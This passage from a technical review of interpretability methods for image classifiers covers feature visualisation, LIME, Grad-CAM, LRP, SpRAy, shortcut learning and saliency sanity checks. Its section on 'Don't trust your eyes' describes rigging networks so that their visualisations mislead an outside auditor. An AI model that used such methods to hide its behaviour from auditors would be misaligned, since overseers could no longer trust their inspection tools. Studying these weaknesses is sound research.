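The penalty $R$, with strength $\lambda$, discourages images that look unnatural. Without some such constraint, the result is mostly noise. The penalised images can be striking, with patterns that resemble feathers, eyes or wheels, but they are easy to recognise partly because of the penalty the designers chose, not just because of the network.

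Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images help people predict what a unit will do. A test in which a person predicts a model's output is called forward simulation. Participants saw synthetic images that excited a feature map strongly and others that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the synthetic images were informative. The researchers also tested real photographs that excited the feature map in place of the synthetic images, intending this as a simple baseline. With the photographs, participants were right 92% of the time. They were also more confident and, when they answered correctly, 3.7 seconds faster on average.

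The result held up under several variations, though the groups were small, with 10 people in the first experiment and 23 in the second. Experts did no better than lay participants. Feature maps that earlier researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not significant. With a single reference image instead of nine, and no examples of low activation, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. These accuracies are a fairer guide to published figures, which often show one image per unit. The experimenters also made the task as easy as they could by choosing the two test photographs from among those that activated the feature map most and least. The 82% is probably too optimistic for most photographs, which fall between these extremes.

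A synthetic image can also be completely misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that behave normally on photographs while their feature visualisations show whatever the builders choose. Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. The researchers add a small detector $E$, whose output is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and combine the three into a new unit $A$:

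$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E))$$

Because the constant $k$ is very large, the first term is zero for a photograph, where $E = 1$, and $A$ equals $F$, the feather unit. During feature visualisation, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$, the doughnut unit. The algorithm therefore produces a picture of a doughnut for a unit that responds only to feathers in photographs. Detection is easy because an image that starts as noise never looks like a photograph at any stage, and the detector was right 99.5% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer of a network like this, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could rearrange the visualisations at will, or make units display the *Mona Lisa*. With another method, which needs no detector, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 show nearly the same image,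 with no loss of accuracy.

These manipulations require access to the network's weights, so a company could in principle use them on its own network to hide something from an outside auditor who relied on feature visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues devised a different test for networks that nobody has tampered with. If a synthetic image for the class "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity in every layer of an ordinary network, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where the synthetic cat had about as much in common with photographs of pizzas as with photographs of cats. It rose only in the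 last third, so the network reaches the same class score for synthetic images and photographs through largely different processing.

They also proved that improving the method can't guarantee reliability as long as it works by maximising activation. Even in the best case, a user knows only which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those two values are. If the user predicts the activation for another image by guessing the midpoint between the two values, the guess is wrong by at most half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit there is another with the same two extreme images and values that behaves differently in between. This remains true if the user knows that the function is a neural network, or even that it only ever rises as its inputs rise.

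The theorem is compatible with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured. It concerns what a user can be sure of for every possible network, while the experiment measured average success on one real network, with test photographs from the extremes. People also bring prior knowledge, such as that things with feathers tend to look alike. Synthetic images can therefore give good hints about a network that was not built to mislead, but they provide no assurance about an unfamiliar one. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploration, not confirmation, and always together with real photographs that activate the same unit. They add that other researchers have since found ways to manipulate which photographs activate a unit.

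## The wolf and husky experiment and the first studies of trust

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed that people could decide whether to trust a classifier by looking at explanations of its individual predictions, and tested the idea with human participants. They named their method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas integrated gradients and Grad-CAM need access to its weights.

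### How LIME explains an image

LIME hides parts of an image and records how the classifier's output changes. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe what the standard program does:

1. It splits the image into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A photograph typically has about 100.
2. It makes 1,000 altered copies of the image. In each copy, every segment has an even chance of being off, in which case the program paints it over with its own average colour or with a fixed colour such as grey.
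3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class in question.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more of the original image remains.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which segments were on.
6. It shows the segments with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if segment $j$ is on in copy $i$ and 0 if it is off, and let $y_i$ be the classifier's output for that copy. Apart from a small penalty on large coefficients, the program chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

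$$\sum_i \pi_i\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t_i})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the fraction of segments that are off in copy $i$, and $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. A copy's weight is 0.98 when a tenth of its segments are off, 0.50 when half are off, and 0.02 when nine tenths are off.

Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 whenever one patch of snow is visible and 0.2 whenever it is hidden, whatever else is in the picture. The snow's coefficient is then 0.7, and every other coefficient is zero, including those of the segments that cover the animal.

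LIME's coefficients are harder to interpret when a classifier needs several segments at once. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that responds only if all of $p$ segments are present, and found that each segment receives a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. With five segments that is 1/16, although hiding any one of them would change the output from 1 to 0. They also note that a segment can get a coefficient near zero if it resembles its replacement, even if the classifier depends on it. Evenly white snow stays white when replaced with its own average colour, so with the default setting LIME could give it a coefficient near zero. The 2016 paper turned segments grey instead, which avoids this problem for snow. Integrated gradients likewise assigns zero to pixels that match its baseline. For sufficiently smooth models, Garreau and Mardaoui found that a segment's LIME coefficient is similar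 to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, so agreement between the two methods is only weak confirmation of either.

Among other limits, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no choice of segments can explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". They tested LIME's faithfulness on simple text classifiers that used at most ten words per prediction, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. In their 2025 survey, *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues still count LIME among the most prominent model-agnostic methods, but they list fidelity and stability as continuing problems, which researchers have tried to fix with many variants.

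### Twenty-seven students and a bad classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of an early layer of Inception, a network that Google had already trained, for these photographs. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

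The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it took a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators independently read the answers, and the majority decided whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

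| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students who named snow beforehand had all suggested other features as well. Afterwards they were much more certain about the snow.

The snow result is better evidence than the trust result. The researchers knew from the 60 extra photographs that snow was the right answer, and at least 13 students gave that answer only after seeing the explanations. The sample was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues noted, but this shift is still too large to put down to chance. The published totals don't show how many students changed their minds in each direction, but a sign test, which assumes that changes in both directions are equally likely, gives a p-value of at most about 0.002. The same test gives a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.09 for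 the fall in trust.

Besides chance, the repeated questioning could explain the change in the students' answers. Every student saw the explanations, so there was no control group. Students who had just been asked how the classifier works might notice the snow without help when they looked at the same ten photographs again, and hearing the same question twice might suggest to them that their first answer was wrong. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) cites the LIME paper as an example of a study without a baseline comparison. In the *Two4Two* study, 30 people saw pictures of artificial animals sorted by a classifier's score, without explanations. The researchers had planted two biases, and 43% of these people spotted one and 47% spotted the other. These rates are close to the 44% of students who named snow before they saw an explanation.

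Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, later repeated the wolf and husky task with the missing controls. They divided 242 people into groups that saw different attribution maps, no maps, or maps that ignored the classifier, and then asked them to predict the classifier's answers on new photographs without any map. In the last of three rounds, people who had trained with Grad-CAM were right 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those without maps and 61% for those whose maps ignored the classifier. This supports the claim that a map can teach people about a shortcut like snow, although the study didn't test LIME or measure trust.

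The students judged only one classifier, and it deserved no trust, so any fall in trust counted as a success. A control group would not have fixed this. The table would look the same if LIME's explanations made people suspicious of every classifier, for instance because patches of a photograph look like a strange basis for a decision. An experiment on justified trust also needs a sound classifier, so that the researchers can check whether people still trust it after seeing the explanations. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) included one. Its 54 participants tended to rate the sound classifier above one that relied on backgrounds, though the median ratings were equal with integrated gradients.

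The task was also about as easy as it could be, and easier than finding a shortcut that nobody suspects. The researchers had planted a single shortcut that fills its own region of the picture and has an everyday name, and the students had studied this kind of failure.

### When test accuracy picks the wrong classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations because they thought accuracy on held-out test data could mislead. Their main example is a text classifier that sorts messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. In a companion article for O'Reilly, *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations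 (LIME)*, the researchers add that accuracy was so high because the test messages contain the same pattern.

To estimate real performance, they collected 819 web pages on each subject from other sources. They also trained a second classifier on the messages after manually removing many of the words that do not generalise.

| | Accuracy on test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
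| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little about religion. A developer who relied on accuracy on the test messages would still have chosen it.

The researchers then asked online crowd workers, who were not experts in machine learning, which classifier would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six messages, with each classifier's most important words side by side. The task had four versions, with 100 workers each. The important words were found using either LIME or a cruder method that deletes words one at a time, and the messages were either random or chosen for variety. The workers were good at picking the better classifier in all four versions, and did best with LIME and the varied messages.

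This design is stronger than the wolf and husky experiment. One classifier deserved more trust than the other, the researchers had measured the difference on separate data, and general suspicion would not have helped anyone choose. But it had no group that saw the messages and predictions without explanations, and it compared only one pair of classifiers. The less reliable classifier also had the odder explanations, since header words have nothing to do with religion, so workers who simply preferred the more plausible list would have chosen correctly. Choosing this way would mislead them if a sound classifier used unfamiliar but valid evidence, or if a bad one produced sensible-looking lists.

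A further experiment measured the classifier's performance instead of people's trust in it. Workers looked at explanations for the original classifier and marked words that it should not use, and the researchers deleted those words and retrained it. After three rounds, which took each worker less than 11 minutes altogether, the retrained classifiers did much better on the new web pages, which no worker had seen. The improvement is good evidence that the explanations contained usable information about the classifier. However, these explanations were lists of words, and a word has a clearer meaning than a patch of an image.

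Testing on the new web pages had also exposed the bad classifier, without the use of explanations. A developer who can get labelled data from a second source should test on it first. Explanations are more useful when she has no such source, or when she knows something is wrong and has to find out what.

### Rating two networks by their maps

Selvaraju and colleagues also asked people to compare two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, this time using attribution maps. VGG-16 was better, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20 on a standard set of photographs. (This score, out of 100, measures how well a network ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't.) The study used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so participants could not judge the networks by their answers.

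For each photograph, 54 crowd workers saw one map from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability, from +2 if VGG-16 seemed clearly more reliable to −2 if AlexNet did. The order of the networks varied, so a worker who ignored the maps would average about zero. The maps came from two methods. Guided Backpropagation sharpens the gradient map by discarding negative signals as they pass back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM heatmap, so fine detail appears only where the heatmap is strong. VGG-16's average score was +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. In a workshop version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues describe the +1.27 score as "clearly more reliable", although it is closer to +1, which meant "slightly".

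They concluded that the maps help people trust the network that generalises better. The workers did prefer that network, and they can't have known its accuracy. But the study compared only one pair of networks, and these differ in more than accuracy. AlexNet's first layer applies large filters at every fourth pixel, while VGG-16's applies small ones at every pixel, and this alone may make VGG-16's maps look finer. The workers may have seen signs of better classification, or they may just have preferred the better-looking maps. To find out which, researchers would need to test many pairs, including some in which the less accurate network has the more attractive maps.

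Two other findings favour the second interpretation. In a separate test, workers looked at maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and had to decide which kind each map explained. With Guided Backpropagation they were right 44% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers could not tell what these maps explained, but they still used such maps to rate one network above the other. Adebayo and colleagues later found that Guided Backpropagation maps of VGG-16 hardly change when random numbers replace the weights in its upper layers. Yet this method produced most of the effect, +1.00 compared with +1.27.

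Both networks classified every photograph correctly, so the study also can't show whether maps help people reject wrong answers. Someone using a single classifier needs to do that, and a preference between two networks doesn't help her do it.

The same paper uses the maps more convincingly in another experiment. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses in photographs from an image search engine, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. They counted the training photographs and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set, compared with 82% in the original test. The map only suggested what might be wrong, and the count confirmed it, so the conclusion did not depend on trusting the map.

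### A vote between two maps

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) modified Grad-CAM in *Grad-CAM++*. Grad-CAM's heatmaps often cover only part of an object, or miss some objects when an image contains several similar ones. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones, which tends to highlight whole objects.

To test "human trust", the researchers showed 250 photographs to 13 people with no knowledge of the field. Each photograph came with a Grad-CAM map and a Grad-CAM++ map. The participants knew the class of each photograph but not which method had produced each map. They chose the map they felt best described the object, or answered "same". Each photograph was worth one point, divided in proportion to the votes. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM++ inspires greater trust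 in the network.

The vote shows that these 13 people preferred the new maps, but it can't show that anyone's trust became better justified. Both maps of each photograph came from the same VGG-16 network, so any difference in trust must come from the maps rather than the network's reliability, and isn't warranted in the sense of Jacovi, Miller and colleagues.

The vote could not show whether a better map helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is one way it could improve trust. The researchers had chosen the five classes that the network recognised best, so there were few errors to catch, and nobody had to accept or reject a prediction. Participants chose the map that best described the object, rather than the one that better explained the network, and they could do this without knowing anything about the network. An outline of the object drawn by hand would probably have beaten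 both methods. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by showing the network only the highlighted parts of each image. Grad-CAM++ did better on most of those measures, which is stronger evidence for the method than the vote.

Votes like this can do harm if researchers use them to decide which methods to develop. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones and warns that methods tuned to what people like may build their cognitive biases into the explanations. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) compare designing explanations for trust to "metric hacking" in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, because it can raise trust above the level that experience with the system would produce. They recommend giving everyone the same task, withholding the explanation from a randomly chosen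 group, and comparing how well the groups perform. They think trust will grow without separate encouragement as people use a system that is reliable and helps them.

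## A source tag in horse photographs

In the wolf and husky experiment, the researchers planted the shortcut themselves. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used attribution maps to find shortcuts that nobody had planted, in photographs that had been a public benchmark for years. They compare a classifier that relies on such a shortcut to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions. Their study is probably the best evidence that attribution maps can help find faults, in large part because of what they did after looking at the maps.

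### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, had proposed four years earlier. A gradient map shows which small changes would alter the class score. LRP instead divides up the score itself. It starts at the output and works backwards, and at each neuron it shares out the relevance that the neuron has received among the neuron's inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed. If input $x_i$ reaches neuron $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and its relevance is

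$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

The outer sum is needed because one input usually feeds several neurons and receives a share of relevance from each. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the class score.

For example, a neuron with inputs 3 and 1 and weights 1 and −1 has contributions of 3 and −1, so its output is 2. If that output is the class score, the inputs share 2 units of relevance in proportion to their contributions. The first input gets 3/2 of the total, which is 3, and the second gets −1/2 of it, which is −1. The negative share marks evidence against the class.

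When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and this simple rule becomes unstable, so LRP has several variants. For their neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used one that distributes twice the relevance among the positive contributions and offsets the excess by assigning negative relevance to the negative ones, which gives 4 and −2 in the example. Another variant ignores negative contributions and gives 2 and 0. The simple rule and both variants all give values that add up to 2, so, as with integrated gradients, the total does not determine the map.

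### What the maps showed about horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design. The Fisher vector classifier measures small patches of a photograph, summarises the measurements in a long list of numbers that has separate entries for different areas of the picture, and applies a linear classifier to the list. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60 for the network.

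The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, but on some photographs the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag naming the source of the picture. The researchers then found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection, all from one horse-themed website. The tags occurred in both the training and the test photographs, so relying on them raised the measured accuracy.

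They then edited photographs to check. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture a horse only after they pasted in the tag. The second edit is more convincing. Cutting something out of a photograph can lower a score by damaging the picture, but general damage would not make the classifier label a car as a horse.

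The classifier used another shortcut besides the tag. It recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

The two classifiers were trained on different photographs, so the network's better behaviour doesn't show that neural networks resist shortcuts. The network was trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection that includes several horse-like animals, and then on a later edition of PASCAL VOC. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the ImageNet training largely explains why it relied on the animals themselves. The network also had a shortcut of its own.

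### Clustering maps to find the aeroplane shortcut

Someone has to look at a great many maps to find a shortcut that affects only some photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. It works on one class at a time:

1. Compute an attribution map for every photograph of the class.
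2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, here 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Show the groups to a person, who decides whether each one reflects a sensible way of recognising the class.

The third step uses spectral clustering. Let $W$ be a table with a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let $D$ be a table with each map's number of links on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L = D - W$ equals the number of completely separate groups. With four maps linked in two pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now zero, but the jump from 0.1 to 2 still indicates two groups. SpRAy uses such jumps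 to estimate the number of groups, with a normalised version of $L$ so that classes of different sizes are comparable.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups. In one group, the maps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, the hurdles of a show-jumping course. In the other two, they highlighted the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. When the researchers clustered the photographs instead, they got groups of similar scenes that did not reveal the tag, which covers very few pixels.

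They displayed the groups with t-SNE. SpRAy finds the groups without using the plot, so t-SNE's tendency to exaggerate clusters did not affect them. However, they computed the plot from the same links between maps, so its agreement with the groups does not independently confirm them.

SpRAy's more impressive discovery was a flaw in how the neural network classified aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes by eye. SpRAy separated out a small group of aeroplane photographs whose maps highlighted the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled out wide photographs by repeating the pixels along their borders. When the photograph shows an aeroplane in a clear sky, this adds plain blue bands, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane.

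To test this, the researchers made the photographs square in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, with random noise lowering it most, random plain colours less, and sky blue least. Noise might lower a classifier's score for many reasons, so this result alone is not conclusive. But in photographs without aeroplanes, adding plain bands of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was stronger for wide photographs, where the bands lie at the top and bottom, than for upright ones, where they lie at the sides. The shortcut had a real but limited effect, and the researchers judge that the network did not mainly depend on it.

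In both cases, the researchers formed a hypothesis from the maps, using clustering to decide where to look when there were too many maps to check by hand. They needed the edited photographs to establish that the classifier used the tag or the padding. Because the edits test the hypothesis, the method is fairly tolerant of bad maps. If a map had highlighted the tag by mistake, the edit would have had no effect, and the researchers would have lost some time but not published a false conclusion.

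Both classifiers found a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles than in those without, which suggests that both relied on the hurdles. The maps indicated that only the Fisher vector classifier did, while the network responded to the horse and the rider's knees. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network did well on these photographs because they show horses from the front in mid-jump. This may well be right, and if so, the maps revealed something that the accuracy figures did not. But they did not test this conclusion by painting out any hurdles, so it depends on the network's maps being faithful.

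### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Researchers reported during the pandemic that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. To find out what such networks learn, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, with images of the two groups taken from different sources. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital system. Any consistent difference between the sources, even one irrelevant to the disease, would therefore predict the label perfectly.

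The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the original data produced a similar drop, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. The researchers also considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better outside their training hospitals. The drop also remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it did not occur only because the Spanish cases were harder to see.

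DeGrave and colleagues knew all this before they looked at any maps. The maps then helped them investigate what the networks had been using. They made the maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm. For more ideas, the researchers also trained networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs but also frequently added or removed the side markers.

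The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker from the positive image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative one by about a million, and the reverse swap divided the odds by about 280. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds more than the marker had, and none lowered them as much. These random swaps improve on the horse study because they show how much any edit of that size disturbs the network. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tend to be in the positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

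Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with new web pages suggested that developers should test on data from a second source before turning to explanations. DeGrave and colleagues found that such a test can miss shortcuts that work in both sources. The position of the patient, for example, differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets, so a network could use it and still pass part of an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. The maps could not have provided that estimate, because they show where a network responds but not how much of its accuracy depends on each region.

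A map also can't isolate a shortcut that isn't confined to one part of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely available collection of chest X-rays, differ in sharpness and contrast, including over the lungs, where a highlighted region would look medically relevant. The same tests found no such differences in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This fits DeGrave and Janizek's recommendation, in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that each hospital supply both positive and negative cases.

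### Repairing shortcuts

Researchers still use SpRAy, especially in medicine. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies it to brain scans and, as with the aeroplanes, traces a shortcut to how the images were prepared. More recently, researchers have also tried to remove the shortcuts they find.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, combine the two tasks. In one test, they trained a network to recognise melanoma from photographs of skin, some of which contained rulers or a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view. Clustering ordinary attribution maps revealed the circle, which is always in the same place, but photographs with rulers were scattered across the plot. The rulers formed a group only when the researchers clustered the relevance that LRP assigns to units in an internal layer.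 A person still had to decide whether each group reflected a shortcut or an unusual but valid sign of disease. The method then finds a direction in the network's representations that corresponds to the shortcut, based on a few confirmed examples, and uses it to identify more affected images and make the network less sensitive to the shortcut.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues that clustering provides no statistical test for a whole dataset. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings of different models.

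Delzer and Bender (2026) ran the most demanding trial of SpRAy in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained networks on small datasets, mostly of 1,000 images, in which a shortcut almost always agreed with the class label. In most versions, only 10 or 20 images broke the pattern. They used SpRAy to label which images contained the shortcut, since most repair methods need those labels. It produced usable labels for five of nine datasets, and consistently accurate ones only where the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. In photographs of faces with a watermark that was bolder on smiling people, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the bold-watermark group, but only 6 of them had the bolder watermark.

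Delzer and Bender got these results by drawing the groups by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots, because automatic clustering almost never worked. This makes the distortions of such plots a concern. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and doubt that someone without that knowledge could have done as well. The maps that looked clearest to them did not always cluster best. On two datasets, SpRAy grouped images by features they had not intended, such as a black bar on some tissue images. They count this as a failure, but an auditor would want to know about an unexpected feature that correlates with the label.

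The table gives the accuracy of four networks before and after repair, averaged over images with and without the shortcut in each class. A network that relied entirely on the shortcut would score about 50%. RR-ClArC penalises a network for sensitivity to the shortcut's direction, much as Pahde and colleagues do. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs no shortcut labels. It alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

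| Shortcut | Before repair | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Boldness of a watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Size of follicles in medical images | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |
| Colour cast of tissue images | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |

With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC left the follicle network worse than before. CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets, even when its competitors had the true labels, but it had advantages. Bender helped develop it, and its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data. That network replaced an expert, who would have had to judge about 4,000 altered images per dataset. CFKD uses no attribution maps. It finds the shortcut by editing images and checking how the network classifies them, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the car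 and the tag, and then trains the network on the edited images that it misclassified.

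## Attribution maps from networks with random weights

Lapuschkin and colleagues could test what their maps suggested because the source tag was easy to cut out and paste in. Most people who look at an attribution map never make such an edit, so they need other evidence that the map depends on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a basic check in which the map is made again with an untrained network and the two are compared. If the maps look alike, the original is no evidence of what the network learned in training.

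### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the main version of the weight test, researchers replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and make a new map. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. In another version, they randomise a single layer and leave the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

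For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network of the same design trained on the true labels. They argue that if a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

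The weight test randomised Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. Both tests were also run on small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

They measured similarity in several ways. Rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by value and checks how well the two orders agree. They computed it both with and without the signs of the attributions, which makes a difference when a pixel counts strongly for the class in one network and strongly against it in the other. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two maps $A$ and $B$ one small window at a time:

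$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = b\,s, \qquad b = \frac{c_1 + 2m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}, \qquad s = \frac{c_2 + 2k}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

The factor $b$ compares the maps' brightness and $s$ compares their patterns. Within the window, $m$ is a map's mean, $v$ is its variance, $k$ is the covariance of the two maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Identical maps score 1. The last measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. When the researchers compared gradient-based maps with random noise, every measure averaged within 0.005 of zero, so a high score means that two maps have something in common.

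### Maps that hardly changed

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Selvaraju and colleagues had shown crowd workers maps from the two methods that failed to find out which of two networks they would trust. In the weight test, the maps from these two methods stayed almost the same for every network, even when all the weights were random. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues could see no difference between the Guided Backpropagation map and the map from a copy with random weights, so a doctor who found one convincing would have found the other convincing too.

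The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. The rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but it stayed high when signs were ignored, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. The cause is the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the method's formula. With a black baseline, this factor multiplies the gradient by the image, and on MNIST, where the background is black, that alone makes the digit visible. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that an image multiplied by random numbers keeps its visible structure. Two of the method's inventors replied that it passes the randomization test if one keeps the signs. That is correct, but a heatmap that shows only the size of each attribution omits the signs, which are what changed.

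Grad-CAM passed the test, but the evidence is also mixed. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 were among those that changed least when the weights were randomized, and they changed about as little as Guided Backpropagation's.

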